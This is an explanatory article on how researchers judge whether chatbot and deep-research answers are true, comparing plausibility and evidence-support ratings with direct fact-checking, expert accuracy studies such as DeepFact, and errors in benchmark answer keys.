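# Judging whether chatbot answers are true when experts cannot check them: plausibility and evidence-support ratings compared with fact-checking

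## Three questions about an answer: is it true, does it make sense, is it supported?

A dialogue agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it) that answers questions in conversation, often after searching the web. The people who build and study these agents want to know how often the answers are true. They can check the answers against the world, or they can ask people two easier questions: does the answer make sense as a reply, and does the evidence that comes with it support it? In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the easier questions for an agent called Sparrow, reasoning that checking its answers was hard even for experts. These ratings do not measure the same thing as fact-checking, so it matters how well they can stand in for it.

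Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *GopherCite*, showed how two DeepMind models answered when asked how many times Lake Placid, a village in New York State, has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher, an ordinary language model, answered that Lake Placid hosted the Games in 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite, a version of Gopher that searches the web and quotes what it finds, answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives the years as 1932 and 1980.

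GopherCite's answer is true if the village hosted the Games exactly twice, regardless of what is written on Wikipedia. It makes sense because the question asked for a number and the answer gives one. It is supported because someone who reads the quotation needs nothing further to accept the answer. Gopher's answer is false, because the 1936 Winter Games took place in Garmisch-Partenkirchen in Germany, and it came without evidence, so there was no support to judge. But it makes sense as a reply, and a reader who doesn't know the facts has no reason to question the year 1936.

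A claim is one statement in an answer that could be true or false. Gopher's sentence contains three claims, one for each year, and two of them are true. A claim is true, or correct, if it describes the world as it is, regardless of what any source says. A rater is a person who judges answers for an evaluation, and an expert is a rater with training in the subject of the answer. An answer is plausible if a rater finds it a reasonable reply to the question. This is weaker than the everyday meaning, which suggests that something is probably true, although Sparrow's raters were given an explanation of the term that also covered whether the answer could be true. A claim is supported if a rater judges the cited evidence sufficient for it. Direct fact-checking means judging whether a claim is true by looking beyond the evidence that the agent supplied, for instance by opening other sources or redoing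 a calculation.

### How supported and true come apart

Whether a claim is true depends on the claim and the world, while whether it is supported depends on the claim, the quotation next to it and the person who reads both. So either can change without the other changing. Suppose a town has a bridge that opened in 1931, and someone asks an agent when it opened. The town, the bridge and the four answers below are invented.

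| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Answer: 1931. Quotation, from the town archive: "The mayor opened the bridge on 4 May 1931." | Answer: 1913. Quotation, from a tourist leaflet in which the printer swapped two digits: "The bridge has carried traffic since 1913." |
| **Not supported** | Answer: 1931. Quotation, from a page about the engineer: "She designed this bridge and two others in the county." | Answer: 1951. Quotation, from a page about repairs: "Workers repainted the bridge in 1951." |

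The answer "1931" appears twice, and it is just as true with the useless quotation as with the good one. The leaflet is a more troublesome case, because a conscientious rater who has never heard of the town will mark "1913" as supported. The error is in the leaflet itself, so the rater can find it only by checking another source, such as the archive. GopherCite gave this kind of false but supported answer when it said that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

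All four answers about the bridge are plausible because the question asked for a year and each gives one. Checking for plausibility rules out replies that don't answer the question, even if they are true, such as the reply that many bridges are made of steel.

One can also read off the table how a support rate relates to a truth rate. Let *b* be the share of claims that are supported but false, and *c* the share that are true but not supported. The claims that are both supported and true count towards both rates, so they drop out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

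share true − share supported = *c* − *b*

If 70 of 100 claims are supported and true, 10 are supported but false, 10 are true but unsupported, and 10 are neither, then the support rate and the truth rate are both 80%, even though support and truth disagree on 20 claims. The rates match only because the two kinds of disagreement happen to be equally common. There is no reason to expect this in general, since false claims that look supported come from bad sources or slanted quotation, while true claims without support come from careless citing or from facts that no page states. An evaluator who knows only the support rate doesn't know how many claims are supported but false (*b*) or true but unsupported (*c*).

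### From WebGPT to Sparrow

Researchers ask whether an answer is supported because references make its factual accuracy easier to evaluate. The reason has been much the same since 2021, when *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, taught OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model sent queries to the search engine Bing, followed links, scrolled, and copied out passages that looked useful. The software stored each passage with its page title and site name, and the model then wrote an answer from the question and the stored passages. The contractors who compared the answers judged whether each claim had a reliable reference behind it or was common knowledge. This meant they did not have to research the facts themselves, which the researchers thought would have been "difficult and subjective".

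Nakano and colleagues gave two reasons for having raters judge support rather than truth. First, a claim can be technical or vague, which makes it very hard to assess without sources, but it is much easier to judge how well a given set of sources supports it. Second, an unambiguous procedure is easier to write for judging support than for judging truth, so raters should agree with one another more often. Comparing two answers still took a contractor about ten minutes.

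GopherCite followed in March 2022, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). It limited the evidence for each answer to a single quotation, which is faster to judge than a link to a whole page. The software could force the model to quote the page word for word, so raters did not have to check whether the quotation was genuine. Raters saw a question with two answers, each with its quotation. They marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred.

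In September of that year, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, applied both questions to dialogue with Sparrow. Dialogue is more complicated because a user may ask "What do they do up there?" and mean the astronauts from the previous turn, and the agent has to decide at each turn whether to search. When Sparrow did search, raters saw its reply next to a fragment of a search result, about 500 characters at most, and judged plausibility and support as before. DeepMind's public announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), gave the reason: "Verifying Sparrow's answers for correctness is difficult even for experts." The 78% in the same announcement is therefore the share of rated answers that raters judged both plausible and supported, not the share that were true. Glaese and colleagues wrote that such answers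 "are not necessarily factually correct", and some of them fact-checked a small set of conversations to roughly estimate correctness.

DeepMind offered no evidence for its remark about experts, but later work supports it. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had expert evaluators verify claims, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) hid claims with known answers among the material that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields, and the specialists got 60.8% of those hidden claims right. Truth therefore seems hard to measure even for experts, which is a reason to want a substitute, but only a comparison with the facts can show whether plausibility and support together make a good one.

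Glaese and colleagues, who developed Sparrow, link truth to support by counting a statement as correct, roughly, if each factual claim in it is backed by either common sense or evidence from a trustworthy source. They admit that this "rules out some true statements", but defend it as conservative and practical for human raters. Menick and colleagues give an example of such a statement, that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". This is surely true, but someone would have to count to establish it, and there is unlikely to be a page to quote. Glaese and colleagues concede that their definition does not allow for this kind of statistical evidence, which someone has to assemble from many sources.

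The definition excludes the table's true but unsupported claims, unless common sense covers them. The word "conservative" suggests that it excludes some truths but admits no falsehoods. That would hold only if trustworthy sources never made mistakes, and archives have misprints too. Sparrow's raters also did not apply the full definition. They answered a question about whether the evidence convinced them, but none about where it came from, and Sparrow's developers state that they did not investigate the trustworthiness of sources. GopherCite's developers passed on whatever Google returned, while WebGPT's contractors had to rate how trustworthy the references were. A Sparrow answer could therefore pass as supported without being correct by Sparrow's own definition, whether or not it was true.

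All three teams used ratings to improve their models as well as to measure them, so faults that the raters' questions don't cover are liable to go uncorrected in training. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' judgements to predict how a person would rate an unrated answer. They then adjust the agent so that its answers score higher with the reward model, or let it write several answers and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

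### Reports with hundreds of claims

Sparrow gave short replies with one fragment of evidence each, but many agents now write much longer answers. A deep research agent is a dialogue agent that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent runs a search, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, then fetches the pages that look promising and adds their text to a pool of evidence. It repeats this until it decides to stop, then writes the report from the pool. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised a comprehensive report from hundreds of online sources within tens of minutes. By November 2026, Wu, Zhu and colleagues could collect reports from nine such systems for *CompareDR* (2026), including products from OpenAI, Google,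 Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

According to Huang and colleagues, an agent's report may contain hundreds of claims, and a single claim can take hours to verify. Even at one hour per claim, a specialist would need five 40-hour weeks to check a report with 200 claims. Checking each claim against the page it cites is much faster. But Huang and colleagues object that this method skips claims without a citation, which are often the ones that combine several documents, and that it treats support from one text as scientific consensus. The text may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked it because it agreed with the claim.

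Papers in this field use terms for truth and support inconsistently. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) score citations on a measure they call "Fact Check", in which a model judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) compares each claim with the cited page. The claim gets a 1 if the page supports it, and a 0 if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves it uncertain. The best model in their test scored 77%, which they describe as factual accuracy. In the terms used above, this is a support rate, and the share of true claims could be higher or lower. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) also uses "factuality" for the match between claim and source. Huang and colleagues do the reverse, calling a claim "supported" when it holds up against the wider scientific literature, which is direct fact-checking. It is therefore safer to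 interpret a published figure by checking whether the judge could consult only the cited page or any relevant evidence than to rely on its label.

Few evaluations cover both. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an August survey, found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source. The evaluation that Wu and colleagues published three months later does part of this. Their model judge can trigger a check on a claim, which starts with the cited page and extends to a limited search elsewhere if that page does not settle the matter. To keep the work manageable, the judge does this only for claims that could affect its verdict on the report.

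## Checking answers against the facts, and why experts get it wrong

Direct fact-checking turns an answer into a figure, such as "two of its three claims are true". To reach that figure, the checker has to make choices that can change it a good deal, even when nobody disputes the evidence. Suppose a user chatting with an agent about the invented bridge that opened in 1931 asks to hear more. The agent replies: "It opened in 1931 and was the first steel bridge in the county. It's well worth a visit."

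### One short answer, step by step

The checker first splits the reply into claims. The opening sentence contains three: the bridge opened in 1931, it is a steel bridge, and the county had no steel bridge before it. Evaluators choose how finely to split. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) split very finely, using a language model to write out even what a sentence takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique. Their procedure then compares the claims with a retrieved document, so it measures support rather than truth, but fact-checking involves the same kind of splitting. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues keep each sentence whole and fail it if any part fails. This avoids the mistakes that come with splitting, but a sentence with one wrong date scores no better than one that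 is wrong throughout.

Next, the checker adds any missing context to the claim. For example, nobody can look up "it opened in 1931" without knowing which bridge "it" refers to, so the claim has to name the bridge and the town.

The checker then has to search beyond the sources the agent cited. The checker can settle the opening date in a minute using the town archive. "First steel bridge in the county" is harder, because probably no page states it, and the checker would have to list the county's older bridges and find out what each is made of. Whether the checker can settle this claim depends on the time limit. Ten minutes is too short, but two days in the county records might be enough.

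Sources may conflict, as the archive does with the tourist leaflet that gives 1913. The usual advice is to trust a claim if several reputable sources confirm it. Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, tested this advice by writing checking rules based on guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians, then looking for false claims that would pass. The strictest rules required several reputable sources from the model and another found by the rater. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown precognition (paranormal foreknowledge) to exist still passed, with direct or indirect backing from a reference dictionary, a CBC news article, the Encyclopedia Britannica and two books by academics. Dunn counted a source as backing the claim whenever a rater could reasonably read it that way, so this is a worst case and is weak evidence of how often such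 rules fail. Still, it shows why more sources may not help. Dunn suspects that believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, in which case every search for it brings up the believers' side.

The checker then gives each claim a verdict and adds up the verdicts. Suppose the date and the steel are correct, the checker runs out of time to resolve "first", and "well worth a visit" is an opinion. The share of the reply that is true is 100% if the checker drops the unresolved claim (two of two), 67% if an unresolved claim counts as a failure (two of three), and 50% if the opinion also counts as a failure (two of four). If the checker scores whole sentences instead, the share is 0%, because the only sentence that contains facts has an unresolved part. Evaluators have used all four conventions. Huang and colleagues use the last one, and they merge "inconclusive" with "contradictory"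 when they score.

### FActScore and SAFE

Early attempts to automate this procedure checked small claims with quick searches. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) has a language model split a text into atomic facts and compare each one with a trusted reference. The score is the share of facts that the reference supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed reference with Google Search. The model sends a series of queries for each fact and judges whether it is supported from the short extracts in the results.

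Later tests showed the limits of both. Lewis and colleagues object that FActScore treats every claim in isolation and counts opinions and admissions of ignorance as errors, so an agent that declines to guess scores no better than one that guesses wrong. They also found that cutting a reply into sentences before looking for claims lowered FActScore's accuracy by 4% to 12% in tests on two datasets with two models, because it lost content that was only implied.

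SAFE did badly on deep research reports. On DeepFact's test claims, it agreed with the experts' final verdicts 55.9% of the time. When it accepted a claim, it was right 76% of the time, but it accepted only 41% of the claims the experts upheld, because it tended to reject a claim whenever the search returned no matching extract. Three similar checkers, Factcheck-GPT, VeriScore and FIRE, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. By Huang and colleagues' figures, the experts upheld about 60% of the test claims, so a program that accepted every claim without checking it would have scored slightly higher than all four.

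These checkers look for a passage that states the claim, but claims in a research report often have no such passage. Huang and colleagues built a more thorough checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds, and then returns to each document with detailed questions that the summary may not answer. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches again. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, the language model the other checkers used, and 87.2% with the newer GPT-5. Both scores somewhat overstate how well it performs because of how the experts reached their verdicts.

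### Why specialists struggle

Before recruiting anyone, Huang and colleagues checked some reports in-house and noted what went wrong. They found that expertise was much narrower than job titles suggest. An annotator with PhD-level knowledge of reinforcement learning for language models was often slower and less reliable on a report about retrieval (how such models look up documents), although both topics belong to language-model research. People's knowledge also went out of date when they changed topics. Senior researchers, such as faculty members, knew the field more broadly than PhD students but were often less alert to fine detail.

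Annotators were also short on time and attention. Hard claims took hours to check because annotators had to combine evidence scattered across technical papers. They concentrated well on the first several claims, but less well as the session went on.

Many errors also involve a qualifier that a knowledgeable reader skims over. SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims with verdicts, lists as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind this verdict found no convincing link for *common* variants of the gene, but the claim leaves out the word "common", which makes it false. The study also estimated about twice the risk for a rare mutation, though with a wide margin of error, and other research treats CHEK2 as a gene that raises the risk.

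Other claims have no settled answer. SciFact also lists as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study found no increase, but newer studies that followed patients for longer report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies cover a wider range of conditions, so they don't strictly contradict the older one. Two competent experts could give different verdicts, depending on which papers they had read and how literally they took "serious events".

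### DeepFact: known answers hidden among the claims

To measure how often experts get such claims right, Huang and colleagues tested PhD students under favourable conditions. Each student had published as a first author in the area they checked and had experience as a reviewer. Each wrote six research questions in their speciality, and three deep research systems answered them, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one built on an open model. The students then each chose one report per system, picking those they felt most confident about checking. They earned about $30 an hour and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

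The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. At three reports per expert, that implies only five experts. Huang and colleagues drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring those central to its argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

The 621 include 143 known-answer claims, whose truth the evaluators knew in advance. For 120 of these, Huang and colleagues took a sentence from a report and planted an error in it. They only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong, which is far easier than checking a claim from scratch. One change swapped the names of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, crediting each with the other's finding. Another changed "about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. A third, in a claim about a study of people learning languages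 on Duolingo, changed perseverance from "among the factors" behind good listening scores to "the primary factor". The other 23 claims were true. Each was a narrow statement with a citation, and a model and then a person had confirmed that the citation supported it.

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. About a month after the checking ended, Huang and colleagues showed the experts how they had made these claims. The experts then accepted 99.3% of the known answers, which suggests that the answers are sound.

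### Does 60.8% carry over to ordinary claims?

The experts got 56 of the 143 known-answer claims wrong. Only 23 of the claims were true and the other 120 were planted errors, so even if the experts wrongly rejected every true claim, they must have accepted at least 33 planted errors. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors (33 to 56 of 120), which is a poor result for specialists who knew that the material contained tests.

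The experts' error rate of about four in ten may not hold for ordinary claims, which are mostly true, because 84% of the known-answer claims were false. A rater who rejected every known-answer claim would have scored 84%. Leaving out the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set failed in the end, and the share in whole reports is probably lower, since Huang and colleagues deliberately sampled doubtful claims. How well the experts would do on that mix depends on how they split their mistakes between true and false claims, which can't be worked out from their 60.8% accuracy alone. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, and at those rates they would score about 87% on a mix with 27% false claims. If they accepted only half of the true claims, they would score about 53% on the same mix.

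The planted errors may also be harder or easier to spot than natural ones. Huang and colleagues modelled them on mistakes they had seen in real reports, which makes the comparison more credible. But an expert who is thinking about the biology can easily miss a swap of two authors' names, and a reader might care less about that than about a wrong dose. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that specialists who check claims in their own field, at a realistic pace, miss a large share of plausible errors. An evaluator who treats their verdicts as the truth will count many false claims as true.

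### Experts as auditors of an agent's verdicts

The experts did much better when they had another verdict to consider. After the first round, Huang and colleagues ran three more in which an AI agent checked the same claims. Where the agent's verdict differed from the current one, the expert read the agent's reasons and decided whether to change the current verdict. The experts knew that both they and the agents made mistakes, but not how good each agent was.

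| Round | Agent that the experts audited | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues also show who corrected or misled whom. Their percentages match the first audit round, and converted into claims they come to this:

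| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims (of 143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |

The agent alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%. The experts alone were right on 61%, and the experts auditing the agent were right on 80%. The experts didn't simply defer to the agent. They changed their answers in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent was right and they were wrong, but kept them in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the agent was wrong. The 16 claims that both got wrong were never corrected, and they make up more than half of the 28 errors that remained after this round. An audit that starts from disagreements misses shared mistakes until a better agent disagrees with the experts on them.

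Some of the improvement could have come from practice, because the experts saw many of the same claims up to four times and got to know the reports and the literature better. Huang and colleagues had no control group that checked the claims again without an agent, so nobody can say how much a second look alone would have achieved. The experts had little reason to look again at the 16 uncorrected claims, because the agent had agreed with them, so those claims don't show that a second look achieves nothing. Accuracy kept rising while the experts spent less and less time, which suggests that the agents mattered. The last two rounds together took 13% of the expert hours and removed about half of the errors that the first audit had left.

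DeepFact-Eval's scores of 83.4% and 87.2% are flattering because they are measured against verdicts that experts settled on after auditing its own proposals in two of the three rounds. Any mistake that it persuaded an expert to accept counts as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit the verdicts to an agent's style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

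The whole project took over 400 expert hours for 944 claims, including 323 checked in-house. That averages about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds, far below the hours that a hard claim can need. At $30 an hour, the total comes to more than $12,000. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. For a report with 200 claims, checking would cost roughly $230 one claim at a time or $40 in groups of ten.

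### Agreement between experts is not accuracy

Most evaluations have no known-answer claims. They report how often their raters agree, and readers tend to take high agreement as a sign that the verdicts are right. The two are related only under an assumption that often fails. If two raters work independently and each gives the right true-or-false verdict with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

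probability of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two independent raters who each judge true-or-false claims correctly 90% of the time agree on 82% of them, but if each is correct only 60.8% of the time, they agree on just 52%. Among independent raters who do better than chance, more agreement therefore means more accuracy. But raters who share a textbook, a search engine or a misconception are not independent, and they can agree on every claim while being wrong about many.

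A second expert may not form a separate opinion. In the pilot for DeepFact, second annotators whose speciality did not quite match the topic often deferred to the first annotator or settled on the same superficial judgement. This raised agreement without improving the verdicts.

Lewis and colleagues report two sets of human verdicts that can't both be right. Their three annotators, all linguistics students, labelled 888 claims from four existing datasets and agreed closely (0.83, where 1 is perfect), but they disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 26.4% of the replies. Mostly they found something unverifiable in a reply that the original annotators had accepted. In 34 replies this was an unsupported or contradicted claim, and in 18 it was an opinion or an expression of uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues note that different instructions may explain part of the gap. If so, each group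 agreed on how to apply its own rules, and we can't tell from the agreement figure which rules match the facts.

Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement, because when two raters give opposite verdicts on a claim, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of claims, their average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement doesn't prove that there are no errors, since both raters can be wrong about the same claim.

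### Errors in answer keys that experts wrote

Experts seem better placed to judge answers when they write the questions themselves, since they can choose ones they know the answers to. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,500 very hard questions, each with an answer key, from a large group of contributors. AI companies have widely used the exam to measure their models.

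FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, used one of its agents and human experts to check the chemistry and biology answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam against published papers. The Decoder reported the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, adding that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) says that the audit covered 321 questions and that about a fifth fell into a "nuanced" category, where the verdict depends on interpretation. The exam's makers did their own check of a health-related subset and found an error rate of 18%.

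Ríos traces the errors to how the exam's makers selected questions, which was meant to keep only those that leading models failed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of the submitted answer keys are wrong and the models answer 80% of the questions correctly. Only a fifth of the questions with a correct key pass the filter, or 19% of all submissions. Nearly all of the questions with a wrong key pass, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The finished exam then has about 5 wrong keys for every 19 correct ones, so about 21% of its keys are wrong. That share rises as the models improve, and is more than half if they answer 95% of the questions correctly.

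Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models tried to reproduce the answer, and in-house experts made the decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. For the remaining 689, they could not establish whether the question and answer were valid, for instance because experts disagreed or the question needed unusual assumptions. Not every repaired question had a wrong answer, since reviewers also fixed notation and faulty worked solutions. Model scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. If the overall gain comes mainly from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the set.

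The share looks higher still in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The grading marked every attempt wrong on 98 of them. Physics PhD students then reviewed these 98 and found the question or its key at fault in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in 8. One key gives −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative. The contributor had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line, which should have given 2 − √2.

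Like the audits in DeepFact, this review covered only disagreements. Nobody re-examined the 104 questions on which the model had matched the key at least once, so any errors that the model shared with the key remain. After removing the 86 defective questions, Ansari and colleagues retested the model on the other 116, and its average score rose from 47% to 79%. But those 116 included the 104 questions on which the model had already matched the key, so a rise was almost certain. Their work on two other physics tests avoids this problem because the specialists did not choose questions based on the model's answers. They reviewed all 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and found defects in 30. On CritPt, they reviewed 56 of the 70 questions, because experts in some subfields were scarce, and found defects in 21.

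The reviewers could be wrong too. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the rejected questions across four physics tests, and a third review settled the 56 cases where their labels differed. Most of these disagreements were about whether the answer key or the grading was at fault, but in 22 cases the students disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake at all. They had also seen an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which may have influenced both in the same direction.

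The same pattern appears in ExpertQA, a collection of expert verdicts on chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues took 200 statements that experts had marked as definitely correct or definitely incorrect, the most confident labels available. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the experts' on 90 of them. Other experts rechecked 30 of these 90 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

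Evaluators have responded with smaller, more carefully reviewed question sets. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. To find out how accurate its answer key is, someone would have to review a random sample of questions, including those where the models' answers match the key.

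Even leading specialists' solutions to a small set of problems needed correction. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from the people who had solved them. The team initially marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When consulted, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

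### Where direct checking works well

Chandra and colleagues could correct their answer key with some confidence because they had given values for the physical quantities in every problem, so that each had a numerical answer nobody could easily guess. When an expert and a model separately arrive at the same long decimal, they are very unlikely to have done so by luck, or by making the same error, unless both copied it from the same place. Agreement on true-or-false verdicts doesn't offer this protection, because two checkers who guess on a claim will agree half the time.

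Asking for a number also makes grading simpler. The automatic grader of PHYBench, another physics test, gave no credit for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 answers on that test and found that 40 were correct but had been rejected by the grader for similar reasons.

The question must also specify everything the answer depends on. One CritPt problem is to find the lowest energy of a magnetic model, but it leaves out which of two common conventions to use for the spins, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. An expert who always uses the same convention may not notice that there is a choice. Chandra and colleagues found two such gaps in their own problems after the final runs, and changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had used.

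Many everyday questions meet these conditions. For example, the question of how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics has one settled answer, which a checker can find in independent records within minutes and compare with the agent's reply. Direct checking is the obvious method for dates, counts, names and calculations that someone can redo. A research report's claim about which factor matters most for language learners is different, because it has no single value to compare, its truth may depend on a word like "primary", and the evidence is spread over studies that only a few people have read.

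## Judging whether an answer makes sense

Asking raters whether an answer makes sense as a reply takes the least work, because they need only the user's question and the answer. Menick and colleagues told GopherCite's raters that a plausible answer is "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". Raters had to reject an answer if it was off topic or incoherent, or if they could not tell whether it made sense as a reply. This instruction does not cover whether the answer is likely to be true.

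A false answer can therefore be plausible, as Gopher's answer about Lake Placid was. In another test, GopherCite was asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", which celebrates Llanelli's rugby victory over New Zealand in October 1972. It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977". That date is more than four years too late, and it was a Thursday. Raters marked the answer as plausible, which was correct under the instruction.

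Another question was why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. GopherCite answered: "Because strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside." It quoted a web page of strawberry facts containing this exact statement, so raters marked the answer as supported. But they marked it as not plausible, because it repeated the fact the user wanted explained and gave no cause. Raters could see this without knowing any botany, and the answer would have failed for this reason even if the claim were true. The claim is also wrong, since botanists regard each speck on a strawberry as a small fruit with a seed inside.

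### Three meanings of "plausible"

Raters may still have the everyday meaning of "plausible", "probably true", in mind. When asked who had died doing the luge at the Olympics, a conversational version of Gopher replied that the only fatal crash was at Pyeongchang in 2018, when a South Korean athlete lost control at about 60 miles per hour. No luge athlete died at Pyeongchang, but the reply is reasonable in the sense that it addresses the question. Whether it seems likely depends on the rater. Someone who remembers that the Georgian athlete Nodar Kumaritashvili died at Vancouver in 2010 will reject it, but others may find the place, year and speed persuasive.

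Researchers who study how AI systems explain their decisions call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast this with a "faithful" explanation, which accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the prediction really depended on the defendant's postcode, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, because the judge would mistake the stated reason for the real one.

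Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility, even if the evaluator wanted to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although they would learn nothing about how the model works.

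That only works because the inventors tied how the explanation looks to whether the output is correct. Convincing explanations can also accompany wrong outputs, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as persuasiveness, whether or not the model was correct. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful, but GPT-4o, not people, scored plausibility, and the sample was small. GopherCite's quotations need not be faithful either, because Menick and colleagues trained the model to quote evidence that agrees with its answer, which may not be what led it to the answer.

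### How tone and length change what seems true

Most experiments have asked people whether an answer or its reasoning is correct, not whether it is a reasonable reply. Their results are relevant to GopherCite's question if raters start judging whether the reply is true instead of whether it is reasonable.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or authoritatively, in simple words or in technical ones. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Crowdworkers marked each answer for several kinds of error, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves, about 60 in each style. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

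| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers' figure is more than half of the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth for authoritative ones. An evaluator relying on the crowdworkers would rank authoritative answers as the most accurate and cautious ones as the least, but the researchers found the fewest errors in cautious answers. The researchers checked so few answers per style that their figures could be off by about ten percentage points, so the true order is uncertain. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, so their individual claims were not necessarily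 more accurate.

Technical vocabulary made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers reported. Grammar couldn't help distinguish better answers from worse ones, because crowdworkers in an earlier part of the study found language mistakes in only about 1% of answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them directly how likely each answer was to be correct. The 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, they were more confident in the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, were higher for the correct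 answer 75% to 78% of the time.

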